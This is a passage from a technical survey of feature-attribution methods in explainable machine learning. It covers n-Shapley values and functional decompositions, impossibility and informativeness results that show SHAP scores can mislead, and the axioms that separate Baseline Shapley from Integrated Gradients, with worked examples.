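Every row adds up to 1, since there are three features and three pairs. But at order 2 each feature has a negative score, even though no feature has a main effect and no pair has an interaction of its own. An n-Shapley explanation therefore differs from a decomposition that stops at order n, which at n = 2 would be zero everywhere. The n-Shapley explanation spreads the missing higher-order component over smaller groups to keep the total correct. Other rules spread it differently. For example, the Shapley-Taylor index, another extension of the Shapley value to groups, gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3 here. When the model's order exceeds n, part of the explanation comes from the rule rather than the model.

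n-Shapley values can also remove the vertical spread that interactions cause in plots of SHAP scores. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicts from the most similar cases in the training data, to tell from ten census features whether a Californian earned more than $50,000. When they plotted the SHAP score of age against age, the points were scattered around a trend. They then drew the same plot for the individual score of age at n = 2, n = 4 and n = 10. As n rose, the interactions of age with other features moved out of its individual score into scores of their own, and at n = 10 the points formed a single curve, the main effect of age.

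Bordt and von Luxburg also use the components to measure roughly how much interaction a model contains. They average the number of features per component, weighting each component by its absolute size. If the features in the running example only take the values 1 and −1, both components always have size 1 and the average is 1.5. On four small data sets, they compared GAMs without interactions, boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers, but no neural networks. The GAMs were nearly as accurate as the other models. The nearest-neighbor classifiers tended to be less accurate than the GAMs, despite containing a great deal of high-order interaction. A model with a complicated decomposition is not necessarily hard to explain, since one can explain a nearest-neighbor classifier's prediction by showing the neighbors that determined it.

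### The recovery theorem

The main positive result concerns models of limited order. Suppose f is a GAM of order n. Then its n-Shapley values are exactly the components of its Shapley-GAM, provided that one of two conditions holds:

- the value function is interventional, or
- the value function is conditional and the features are independent.

SHAP scores therefore recover a GAM without interactions, and Shapley interaction values recover a GAM with pairwise interactions. The theorem also covers the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, which extend SHAP to groups of features. Both give the same scores as Shapley interaction values when n is at least the order of the model.

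To prove this, Bordt and von Luxburg first show that the order-n score of a group equals the group's component plus a weighted sum of components with more than n features. The remaining step is to show that those larger components are zero. The proof that the Hoeffding decomposition keeps a model's order also works here, provided that the average of a piece of f stays the same when we learn the value of a feature that piece does not use. The interventional average always has this property, because it draws the missing features without regard to the known ones. The conditional average has it when the features are independent, but may not when they are dependent.

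Gevaert and Saeys also separate interventional from conditional SHAP, but by a different criterion. They call a decomposition minimal if it contains no interactions that another decomposition of the same function could avoid. The decomposition behind interventional SHAP is minimal, and the one behind conditional SHAP is not.

For an additive model, interventional SHAP returns each feature's curve, shifted up or down by a constant, however strongly the features depend on one another. For a model with interactions, the theorem guarantees only one particular way of writing f as a GAM, which depends on the value function and the distribution of the features. Training a GAM with pairwise terms may divide its effects differently between main effects and pairs, as in the unpurified models of Lengerich and colleagues. The scores then will not match the terms stored in the model, although both add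 up to the same predictions.

Bordt and von Luxburg tested the additive case with software used in practice. They trained a GAM without interactions on ten census features to predict whether a person commutes for more than 20 minutes, then ran Kernel SHAP, the approximation method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, with its default settings. For a feature that codes the area where the person works, the estimated scores lay almost exactly on the curve that the GAM had learned. Bordt and von Luxburg call this a simple example, and it covers one feature of one model, but it shows that approximation error does not always prevent SHAP from recovering the learned curve.

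That curve was a step function. It is flat almost everywhere, so its slope at a typical input is zero, but its SHAP scores are not. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that, contrary to a common belief, Shapley values do not approximate the model in the neighborhood of x. Interventional SHAP evaluates f at points that combine some values from x with others from the baseline. These points can be far from x, and the calculation does not use the slope of f at x.

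### Estimating high-order components

The theorems treat the value function as known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate its averages from samples. To find out how much this matters, Bordt and von Luxburg used a function whose decomposition they knew in advance. It divides the unit cube into cells like a k-dimensional checkerboard and returns 0 or 1 depending on the cell's color. The inputs had ten uniformly distributed features, but the function used only k of them, and its only interaction involves all k at once. They estimated the value function from 100 to 1,000,000 samples and repeated each estimate on five random data sets.

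With k = 3, small samples produced false lower-order effects, but these disappeared as the samples grew, and the three-way interaction was estimated precisely. With k = 7, the estimates reliably showed that a high-order interaction was present, but measuring it precisely would have taken prohibitively many samples. This is partly because the dividend of seven features combines 128 values of v, almost all of them estimates with errors, whereas the dividend of three features combines only 8.

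A checkerboard is an extreme case, since all its variation is in one high-order term. Another experiment varied the sample size for a nearest-neighbor classifier trained on the commuting data. With 500 samples per average, the chart of the decomposition at one input contained false interactions among four and five features. With 5,000 samples, it looked almost the same as with all 133,549 observations. The main effects were already precise at 500 samples, but many of the small high-order components were still imprecise at 5,000.

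The chart was more accurate than the individual components because it adds up many of them for each feature, and a sum can be estimated well even when its parts are not. SHAP scores are sums of the same kind. This is a practical reason to use summaries, whether or not people can read a full decomposition. But the estimates relied on computing every value of v, which is feasible for ten features but not for hundreds.

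### One map for many methods

Gevaert and Saeys extend the correspondence beyond Shapley values. They start with removal operators. A removal operator takes a function and a set of features and returns a function that no longer depends on those features. Removing no features must leave the function unchanged. These requirements match subset compliance, and Gevaert and Saeys prove that every rule for decomposing functions comes from some family of removal operators.

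They then consider any explanation method that removes sets of features, records some behavior of the model each time, and combines the results in a weighted sum. The behavior can be the output at x, the error on a data set or the variance of the output. Their representation theorem shows that every such method computes a linear summary of a cooperative game, and that a functional decomposition and the chosen behavior define this game. The theorem covers several methods whose inventors did not have game theory in mind:

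- Occlusion replaces a feature with a fixed value and records the change in output.
- LOCO (leave one covariate out) retrains the model without a feature and records the change in performance.
- LIME, applied to tabular data, removes random sets of features from an input and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

The framework can also make Shapley scores faster to compute. If most of a model's behavior comes from low-order components, an analyst can approximate those components once and then compute the scores for each new input as a weighted sum of their values. Gevaert and Saeys used this idea in PDD-SHAP and found that it greatly reduces the computation needed per explanation when there are many inputs to explain.

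*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) arranges existing methods along two main dimensions. One is how much the feature distribution influences the decomposition. A baseline decomposition replaces missing features with the values of a single reference point, a marginal decomposition uses the interventional value function, and a conditional decomposition uses the conditional value function. The table shows all three for the running example, with normally distributed features of correlation ρ and the average input (0, 0) as the reference point.

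| Component | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | ρ | ρ |
| Main effect of x₁ | x₁ | x₁ − ρ | x₁ + ρx₁² − ρ |
| Main effect of x₂ | 0 | −ρ | ρx₂ + ρx₂² − ρ |
| Interaction | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂ + ρ | x₁x₂ − ρx₂ − ρx₁² − ρx₂² + ρ |

Each column adds up to x₁ + x₁x₂. When ρ = 0, all three are the same, which agrees with a theorem of Fumagalli and colleagues. They proved that if the features are independent and f is linear in each feature separately, the baseline decomposition at the average input matches the other two.

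The marginal decomposition is an average of baseline decompositions. Herren and colleagues show that SHAP scores computed with several reference points are the average of the scores for each point. The same is true of the components. In the running example, the interaction for a reference point (b₁, b₂) is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). Averaging this over reference points drawn from the data gives the marginal interaction, x₁x₂ + ρ.

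The other dimension is how much of the higher-order interactions a feature's score includes. In Fumagalli and colleagues' terms, a pure effect includes none of them, a partial effect includes a share, and a full effect includes them entirely. For the running example with independent features, these effects are as follows.

| Effect | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum at (1, 1) | Methods that use it |
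|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | x₁ | 0 | 1 | Partial dependence plots |
| Partial | x₁ + x₁x₂/2 | x₁x₂/2 | 2 | All versions of SHAP |
| Full | x₁ + x₁x₂ | x₁x₂ | 3 | Occlusion of single features |

Only the partial effects add up to the difference of 2 that needs explaining, because pure effects leave out the interaction and full effects count it once for each feature involved. Sensitivity analysis has the same three levels for the variance of the output. With independent features, the lower Sobol' index is the pure effect, Owen's Shapley value is the partial effect, and the upper Sobol' index is the full effect.

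Computing a single feature's pure or full effect requires only two values of v, whereas computing its exact Shapley value, which is a partial effect, requires all 2^d. Comparing a feature's pure and full effects is therefore a way to look for interactions with little computation, although positive and negative interactions can cancel in a full effect, as they can in a SHAP score.

Fumagalli and colleagues tried this comparison on a language model trained to rate the sentiment of film reviews. The model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" as positive. The word "but" had a negative pure effect, while its partial and full effects were positive. The sign changed because "but" had strong positive pairwise interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". A single score for "but" could not have shown this change. This is only one sentence, but the result makes linguistic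 sense.

One simulation varied the correlation between four features, three of which the model used. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional pure effects of all four features were equally large, including the unused one. The baseline effects did not change with the correlation. Two methods from the same row of the map can therefore assign very different effects to the same feature.

The two frameworks cover slightly different sets of methods. Gevaert and Saeys include LIME for tabular data under certain conditions, but not for images, where the number of segments used as features can vary between inputs. Fumagalli and colleagues regard LIME as related to SHAP but not fully covered by their framework, because it relies on a distance measure. They also say that some gradient-based methods work at a finer level than the framework's components.

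### What the correspondence leaves open

None of these authors conclude that a list of SHAP scores is as informative as a full decomposition. Bordt and von Luxburg state that different models can have the same n-Shapley values at an input whenever n is below d. The pairs of models with equal SHAP scores are examples for n = 1.

Hiabu and colleagues use the same equations to argue for the other side. They accept that interventional SHAP splits each component equally among its features, and conclude that an explanation is global only when it lists every interaction up to the order of the model. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a summary that is exact for additive models is good enough for non-additive models, when the reader may not know which kind of model produced the scores.

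Herren and colleagues find the link to functional ANOVA illuminating but see no obvious practical consequences, because the fields that use the two methods work under such different constraints. SHAP users still have to choose a reference distribution and decide how many of the 2^d expectations to compute. Bordt and von Luxburg say they aim to connect an explanation method with a class of interpretable models, and that they do not claim Shapley values are an appropriate explanation for every function.

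## The case that neither explanation reveals how a complex model behaves

Both sides of that argument assume that a correct explanation helps people understand the model. Some researchers doubt this for models as flexible as neural networks. They start from questions that people want an explanation to answer, such as whether the bank's model would be more likely to approve this applicant if their income were slightly higher, or whether the output for this X-ray depends on the watermark in the corner. The answers depend on how f behaves near x, and SHAP scores may not provide them, even when the model has no interactions.

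### Why a score can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness, which is another name for efficiency: the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].
- Linearity: if f is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Shapley's linearity axiom is broader, since it applies to sums of any games.

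SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to x.

If a model depends on a single feature, the two properties together determine all the scores. That feature must get f(x) − E[f(X)], and every other feature must get zero. E[f(X)] averages f over the whole baseline, including inputs far from x, so changing f far from x changes the score at x.

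Suppose a feature t is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and we want to explain the output at t = 0 of the model

f(t) = t + c · max(0, |t| − 0.5)

The second term is zero when t is within 0.5 of zero, so the output rises there with slope 1 for any c. Over the whole range the second term averages c/8, so the score at 0 is −c/8. This score is 1 when c is −8 and −1 when c is 8. Replacing the first t with −t makes the output fall near zero but changes neither the average nor the score. We therefore cannot tell from any score whether the output rises or falls at 0. A neural network can compute either model exactly with four ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise.

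Bilodeau and colleagues formalize this as a statistical test. The user must choose between two descriptions of what f does when feature j moves by up to δ from its value in x, such as "rising" and "falling". The user sees only the scores at x and applies a rule to them, which may be random. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of choosing "rising" over all the rising models in the class, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of choosing "falling" over all the falling ones. Someone who ignores the scores and chooses "falling" with probability r has a specificity of 1 − r and a sensitivity of r, which add up to 1. They prove that no rule based on complete and linear scores can achieve a higher sum.

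The proof uses a rising model and a falling model with the same scores, so the rule returns "falling" with the same probability r for both. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − r and its sensitivity at most r.

Two assumptions guarantee that such a pair exists. First, feature j varies continuously around x, and the baseline puts some probability outside the neighborhood under study, so the average can be adjusted. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the neighborhood is enough. Second, the class of models is rich enough to include functions that behave as required near x and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not. SHAP does reveal a linear model's slopes, because each feature's score is its slope times the feature's distance from its mean.

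Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that different models can, unsurprisingly, share a list of scores. The theorem shows that these models can differ in exactly the property the user asks about, at any input and for any value of the score. The models in the proof have only main effects, so listing interaction scores for the same input would not help. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which is mainly about feature rankings under collinearity, mistakenly describes the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, even though SHAP has both.

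The theorem is about the worst case, but the score also fails often on simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues compare the signs of the score and the slope at t = 1 for models of the form atⁿ − t, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For baselines in which tⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1, the signs disagree for between a quarter and half of the models. For example, suppose n = 2 and the baseline has an average t of 0 and an average t² of 0.75. The model is increasing at t = 1 if a is above 0.5, but the score is positive only if a is above 4, so the signs disagree for the roughly 31% of models with a between those values.

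People do read scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 Nature paper on eligibility for cancer drug trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

### Experiments, and asking the model directly

To test whether the theorem's conclusion holds for trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in bacteria, and the age of abalone. The other three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 test examples per data set, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then tried to predict from the scores whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering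 it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some tabular datasets, methods that use only the model's behavior near x, including the gradient (the slope of f at x) and LIME, did much better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing, so those results provide little information about SHAP in particular.

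The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem in one respect. The researchers predicted the direction of change by checking whether the score was above a cutoff, and this rule fails even for linear models. The model f(t) = t, with an average input of 0, has a score of −0.5 at t = −0.5, although raising t raises the output. Someone who knew the model was linear could recover the correct slope by dividing the score by the input's deviation from its mean. The experiments are therefore evidence against a common way of reading scores, but the theorem is needed to rule out better ways.

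Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, one can vary the feature at random and check whether the output changes. This works if f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope never exceeds a known limit. If the output changes noticeably at one value, it must then also change at nearby values, and enough random trials will almost certainly hit one of them. Limiting the slope does not make SHAP reliable, because the theorem still holds. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method is practical for a watermark of ten pixels but not for a whole image.

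### Smooth models with misleading scores

Limiting a model's slope also does not stop SHAP from giving a score of 0 to the only feature that can change a prediction. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) respond to critics of their earlier examples, which were classifiers whose class labels had to be treated as numbers. They construct a Lipschitz-continuous regression model with two features, each between 0 and 2. At (1, 1), only the first feature can change the prediction, but it scores 0 and the second feature does not. They also give a differentiable version.

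A polynomial of two independent, uniformly distributed features shows how this can happen:

f(x) = 3(x₁ − 1)² · (1 − 6(x₂ − 1)²)

At (1, 1) the output is 0. Changing x₂ leaves it at 0, because the first factor is 0, but any change in x₁ raises it. The average output is −1. Knowing only x₁ raises the expected output to 0, and knowing only x₂ raises it to 1. Feature x₁ therefore adds 1 if it is known first and −1 if it is known second, so its average, which is its score, is 0. Feature x₂ adds 2 if it is known first and 0 if it is known second, so its score is 1.

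Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Here x₁ = 1 is enough to guarantee the prediction, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. The scores are still the correct Shapley values for the difference between this output and the average. They mislead only readers who want to know which feature could change the output, but it is natural to expect that from a score called feature importance.

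The same researchers have proposed a modified definition of the scores, meant to avoid such cases, in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*. More recently, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) called the use of Shapley values in explainable AI a prime example of a provable lack of rigor and recommended symbolic methods, which derive explanations from the model by logic.

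### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether scores can be used to answer one particular question. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether an explanation provides any information about the model beyond the prediction itself, and they define this precisely in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. The paper also circulated under the title "Informative Post-hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions".

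The argument starts with a class of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees of depth 3. When the user sees the prediction f(x), only the models in the class that return this value at x remain possible. When the user also sees the explanation, only those that would receive the same explanation remain. The explanation is informative if the remaining models have lower Rademacher complexity than those left by the prediction alone.

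Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. Each of n random inputs is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the best fit is the highest average of label times output that any function in the class achieves. The complexity is the average best fit over many draws of inputs and labels. For functions with values between −1 and 1, a class that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, and a class with only one function has a complexity of 0. Trivial exclusions from a class do not lower its complexity. For instance, the gradient of a decision tree is zero at almost every input. Learning that it is zero at x excludes the trees that have a boundary exactly at x, but the remaining trees fit noise just as well, so the gradient is not informative.

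SHAP is also uninformative when tree depth is unlimited. The scores at x depend only on the overall average of f and its values at inputs that share at least one coordinate with x. When the features are continuous, a new random input shares no coordinate with x. A deep tree can put each sampled input in a tiny leaf of its own, give it any label, and use the rest of the space to produce the required scores. Trees that must match the known scores can therefore fit noise as well as trees without that constraint. This holds for every tree being explained, every input and every sample size.

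The result also holds for additive models whose curves are deep trees, even though interventional SHAP recovers the components of additive models exactly. The scores at one input give one point on each curve, and one point does not constrain a curve that can jump anywhere. More scores do not help, because according to Günther and colleagues, uninformative explanations remain uninformative however many are combined.

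For trees of limited depth, SHAP is informative once the sample is large enough. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and if fitting the sampled labels requires all of them, there is little room left to adjust the tree's average output. By efficiency, the scores determine that average, so they rule out some of the trees that fit the labels. But this proof uses only the sum of the scores, so telling the user the model's average output without the scores would also be informative. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

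### Explanations that hold over a region

The two remedies are to use simpler models or to use an explanation that describes the model's behavior over a whole region around x. An anchor, for example, is a rule such as "income above $50,000 and age below 40" that describes a box containing x. The anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth if the classifier gives every input in the box the same label, but not if there are exceptions, because a deep tree can make any sampled inputs exceptions.

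*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to SHAP. It adds to the scores a region and a guarantee that each feature's score changes by no more than a stated tolerance within it. Since the scores add up to the output minus a constant, the output cannot change by more than the sum of the tolerances. If a predicted risk is 0.7 and the tolerances add up to 0.2, the risk stays between 0.5 and 0.9 within the region. If the tolerances are small enough, the explanation is informative for all trees and all continuous functions with values between 0 and 1. Here too, the guarantee makes the explanation informative, since the proof uses only the limits on the output.

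Even stable scores can be misread. For models of heart disease, Günther and colleagues plotted the scores for age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbors. With a random forest of unlimited depth, patients of almost the same age had scores of opposite sign. With shallow boosted trees, the plot looked orderly, and the scores rose with age. Yet raising this patient's age with everything else fixed lowered the predicted risk. The scores of the patient's other features also changed with age, which the plot for age did not show.

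Their proposed card therefore adds a band to the plot. For each neighbor, they vary the age, run the model and record how the prediction changes. The band runs from the smallest change to the largest. A narrow band means that the plot roughly describes how age affects predictions in the region, and a wide band means that the doctor shouldn't read it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of running the model on new inputs.

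These questions have legal consequences in the European Union. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the amended Act, the Article 13 duties apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products. European standards bodies are still developing the detailed standards. In 2025 Günther and colleagues found it hard to imagine that current local explanations could be appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses. In 2026 Günther and colleagues argued that cards could help providers meet Article 13, and that organizations could draw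 on them for the explanations that Article 86 requires.

### Whether the results reach a Hoeffding decomposition

These theorems are about explanations of a single prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns a list of scores at one input, so it does not apply to components that we know as functions. In the example with one feature, the main effect is f minus its average, and its curve shows whether the output rises at 0. But SHAP's attribution function is the same curve. At a single input, the main effect and the SHAP score are the same number, so the theorem covers both.

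A complete decomposition is as informative as possible by the standard of Günther and colleagues, because only one function fits it. But the network's weights would meet that standard equally well. The components of a complete decomposition add up to f, so if f is erratic near x, at least one component must be erratic there too.

Someone who reads the components one at a time can make the same mistake as with SHAP. In the polynomial above, the main effect of x₂ is 2 − 6(x₂ − 1)², which peaks at x₂ = 1. From this curve alone, a reader could conclude that moving x₂ away from 1 lowers the output. But when x₁ = 1, changing x₂ doesn't change the output, because the interaction exactly cancels the main effect. To see this, we have to add up all the components that involve x₂, which is easy with two features but means adding 512 components with ten.

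Analysts usually judge a decomposition that omits interactions among three or more inputs by R², the share of the variance of f that the retained components reproduce. R² measures average accuracy over the data, so even a high R² does not limit the error at a particular input.

Hoeffding components involving at most two features can reproduce almost all of a model's variance and still be far from its output at some inputs. We can show this by adding to the running example x₁ + x₁x₂ a third independent feature and a narrow spike that raises the output by 10 when all three features are within 0.005 of 1. Each feature is uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A random input lands in the spike about once in 42 million draws. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 12, but the components involving at most two features add up to only about 2.1. Those components still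 reproduce more than 99.999% of the variance, and a test set of 100,000 random inputs would almost certainly contain no input in the spike.

We can also change the spike so that it doesn't affect the low-order components at all. We cut the small cube into eight equal cubes and add 10 in four of them and −10 in the other four, so that cubes sharing a face have opposite signs. The additions average to zero over any one feature, so they leave every main effect and pairwise interaction unchanged. Two models can therefore agree on all components up to pairs and still differ by 10 right next to x. This result for truncated decompositions is analogous to the one Bilodeau and colleagues prove for scores.

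SHAP does better at the center of the original spike. Its scores there are about 4.8, 3.8 and 3.3, which add up to 12, and the third feature's large score shows that the model is behaving unusually. But at (1.1, 1, 1), just outside the spike, the scores are about 1.65, 0.55 and 0, which give no sign that the spike is nearby.

Average accuracy limits how many inputs can have large errors. If f has a variance of 2 and R² is 0.99, the mean squared error is 0.02, so at most 2% of inputs can have an error above 1. We can check whether x is one of them by running the model once and comparing its output with the sum of the components. Checking the neighborhood of x takes many more runs. A limit on how steep f can be would also help, because a large error at one input would then extend to nearby inputs and raise the average error. The spike is an extreme case, but tiny, deliberately chosen changes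 to an image can change an image classifier's answer, so abrupt local behavior is possible in trained networks too.

### How SHAP's defenders reply

One reply is that SHAP was never meant to describe the slope of f near x. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* treats SHAP's Kernel SHAP algorithm and seven other methods as approximations of f that differ only in the neighborhood they cover and in how they measure error. Kernel SHAP's neighborhood extends to the baseline, so a method that covers only points close to x will give different answers. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude that attributions are meaningful only relative to assumptions such as the value function and the reference point, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions. This reply defends the scores well, but it means that users need another tool to predict what would happen if a feature changed.

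Günther and colleagues anticipate a related objection, that an explanation should give the reasons for one decision and need not reveal anything else about the model. They answer that explanation algorithms also evaluate f at other inputs, and since its behavior there affects the explanation, we should learn something about that behavior from the explanation.

Defenders can also point out that the theorems allow for every model in a very large class, whereas training produces only some of them. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory does not rule out helpful structure from the training data or the learning algorithm. Whether an explanation is informative also depends on what the user already knows. Scores that are useless to someone who knows nothing about the model can be useful to someone who knows that it is a shallow tree. A provider could therefore make SHAP more useful by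 choosing a simple model and telling users what kind of model it is.

SHAP's exact recovery of additive models supports this reply, and Günther and colleagues extend it to models that are only roughly additive within a region. Suppose that, for each of the d features, the variance left in its score once its value is known averages at most ε. Then some additive model approximates f in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, that limit is 0.01. This is again an average, so a narrow spike in f could go unnoticed. The converse guarantee requires an additive model that is within ε of f everywhere, including at combinations of values that never occur in the data. The variance left in each score is then at most 4ε².

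Christoph Molnar's essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have perfectly defined what it measures. Molnar largely agrees with the criticisms of SHAP and partial dependence plots but treats them mainly as guidance for research. His argument is most convincing for developers, who can investigate a surprising score by changing the input and running the model again, which a loan applicant who receives only the scores usually cannot do.

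## Whether Shapley's axioms settle the answer for continuous inputs

SHAP's reputation rests largely on a theorem that only one set of scores satisfies Shapley's four axioms. The theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks because it takes a game as given, and there are many ways to turn a model with real-valued inputs into a game. Someone can therefore prefer other scores without rejecting any of the axioms.

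### Axioms about a game and axioms about a model

Shapley's axioms apply to the value function v, not to the model f that users care about. The null player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes v, but a feature that f ignores can still change v under the conditional value function, so it may not get the zero that users would like. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the axioms then still hold for v but have no natural interpretation. They conclude that the uniqueness result is meaningless because researchers have built games from models in several ways, with very different scores. That is a little strong, since once we have chosen a game, the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing its total value among the features.

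Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond Shapley Values* that the axioms govern only how to summarize a game's 2^d numbers in d scores. For models with several outputs, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that the four axioms force a separate Shapley value for each output, but only once the game is fixed.

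Deep SHAP, a method for neural networks that Lundberg and Lee also proposed, can satisfy one kind of axiom at each step and still violate the other in its final scores. It applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Take x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then by x₃, x₃ gets half the credit and the others get a quarter each. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets half. Each step divides a game by Shapley's rule, yet the scores depend on how the network computes f, and features with identical roles in f get different scores.

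Even for a fixed game, Lundberg and Lee's three conditions do not quite single out the Shapley values. They left out symmetry because they believed the other conditions implied it, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample in which features are always added in the same order and each one's score is the amount it adds. These scores meet all three conditions, but in the running example, with x₁ always first, they are 1 and 1 at (1, 1) instead of 1.5 and 0.5. With symmetry added, the Shapley values are the only solution.

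### One product, two answers

The natural remedy is to state the axioms for f itself. Sundararajan and Najmi do this for methods that compare an input x with a single baseline point b:

- The scores add up to f(x) − f(b).
- A feature that f ignores gets zero.
- The scores are linear in f.
- If swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in b, they get equal scores.
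- Changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the scores. This is affine scale invariance.

At least two methods satisfy all five. Baseline Shapley uses the value function v(S) = f(x_S, b_S̄), which sets every missing feature to its baseline value. Integrated Gradients instead moves all the features together in a straight line from b to x and credits each feature with the change that its own movement causes:

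IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt

Economists know this formula as the Aumann-Shapley method of dividing costs, after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley.

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give different scores for f = x₁x₂² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Changing either feature alone from 0 to 1 leaves f at 0, and then changing the other raises f to 1. Baseline Shapley averages over both orders, so each feature scores 1/2. Integrated Gradients increases both features together, so both equal t at time t. The slope of f is then x₂² = t² in the first feature and 2x₁x₂ = 2t² in the second. Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3.

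The symmetry axiom cannot be used to choose between them, because it means different things for the game v and the function f. The two features are interchangeable in v, since neither is worth anything alone, so Shapley's axiom requires an equal split. They are not interchangeable in f, where only x₂ is squared, so the axiom for f does not apply. The exponent makes no difference to v because Baseline Shapley evaluates f only at the corners of the square between b and x, where x₁x₂² equals x₁x₂.

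Both answers are nevertheless Shapley values. Suppose we cut each feature's move from 0 to 1 into m equal steps, treat every step as a player, and add up the scores of the steps that belong to each feature. The total for x₁ is then

1/3 + 1/(6m)

This is 1/2 at m = 1, the baseline Shapley value, and 0.35 at m = 10. As m grows, it approaches 1/3, the Integrated Gradients value. Sundararajan and Najmi explain why this convergence occurs for smooth functions in general. When many small steps arrive in random order, all the features advance at nearly the same rate, so the input stays close to the straight line. Shapley's theorem applies at every m, but it does not determine whether the players are whole features or small steps.

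Many other methods lie between baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) restates a theorem about methods that satisfy the first three axioms. If such a method also never gives a negative score when f does not decrease on the way from b to x, then it is an average over paths from b to x on which no feature reverses direction. Baseline Shapley averages over the paths along the edges of the box, and Integrated Gradients uses only the diagonal.

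For x₁x₂² we can work out how much freedom this leaves. Let a path run through the points (u, g(u)). Averaging it with its mirror image, so that the result respects symmetry, gives x₁ a score of

1/3 + ½ ∫₀¹ (g(u) − u)² du

The integral is 0 on the diagonal and reaches its maximum of 1/3 along the edges. The axioms therefore allow x₁ any score from 1/3 to 1/2, and the two well-known methods give the lowest and highest of these scores.

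### Where the axioms are enough

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that axioms much like those above select a single method when f is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. A function is multilinear if it is a sum of products in which no feature has a power above one. Such a function changes at a constant rate along each axis, so its values at the corners of a box determine it everywhere inside. The game contains exactly those corner values, so it has all the information needed to reconstruct the function inside the box. The running example is in the class covered by the theorem, and with baseline (0, 0) both methods give 1.5 and 0.5 at (1, 1).

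One of their examples is a firm's spending on imports, which is the product of the quantity, the foreign price and the exchange rate. If the quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, spending rises by 86. Under the axioms, the quantity accounts for about 8.6 of this increase, the price for 62.3 and the exchange rate for 15.1.

Sun and Sundararajan also prove the converse, that the two methods agree for every baseline and input only if f is in this class. A neural network with curved activations and interactions is normally not in it. If every feature were always 0 or 1, some multilinear function would match the network at every possible input, so the difficulty comes from values between 0 and 1.

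### The axioms that choose a method

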